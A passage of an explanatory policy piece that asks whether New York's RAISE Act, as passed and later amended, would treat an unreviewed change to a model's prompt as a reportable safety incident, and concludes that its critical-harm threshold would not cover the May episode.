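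The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering an edit like the one in May. Its definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including controls on who can modify a model. Bypassing the review of prompt changes looks like such a failure. But the failure also had to show an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The May replies would not have met that test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and made it even less likely to cover such an edit.
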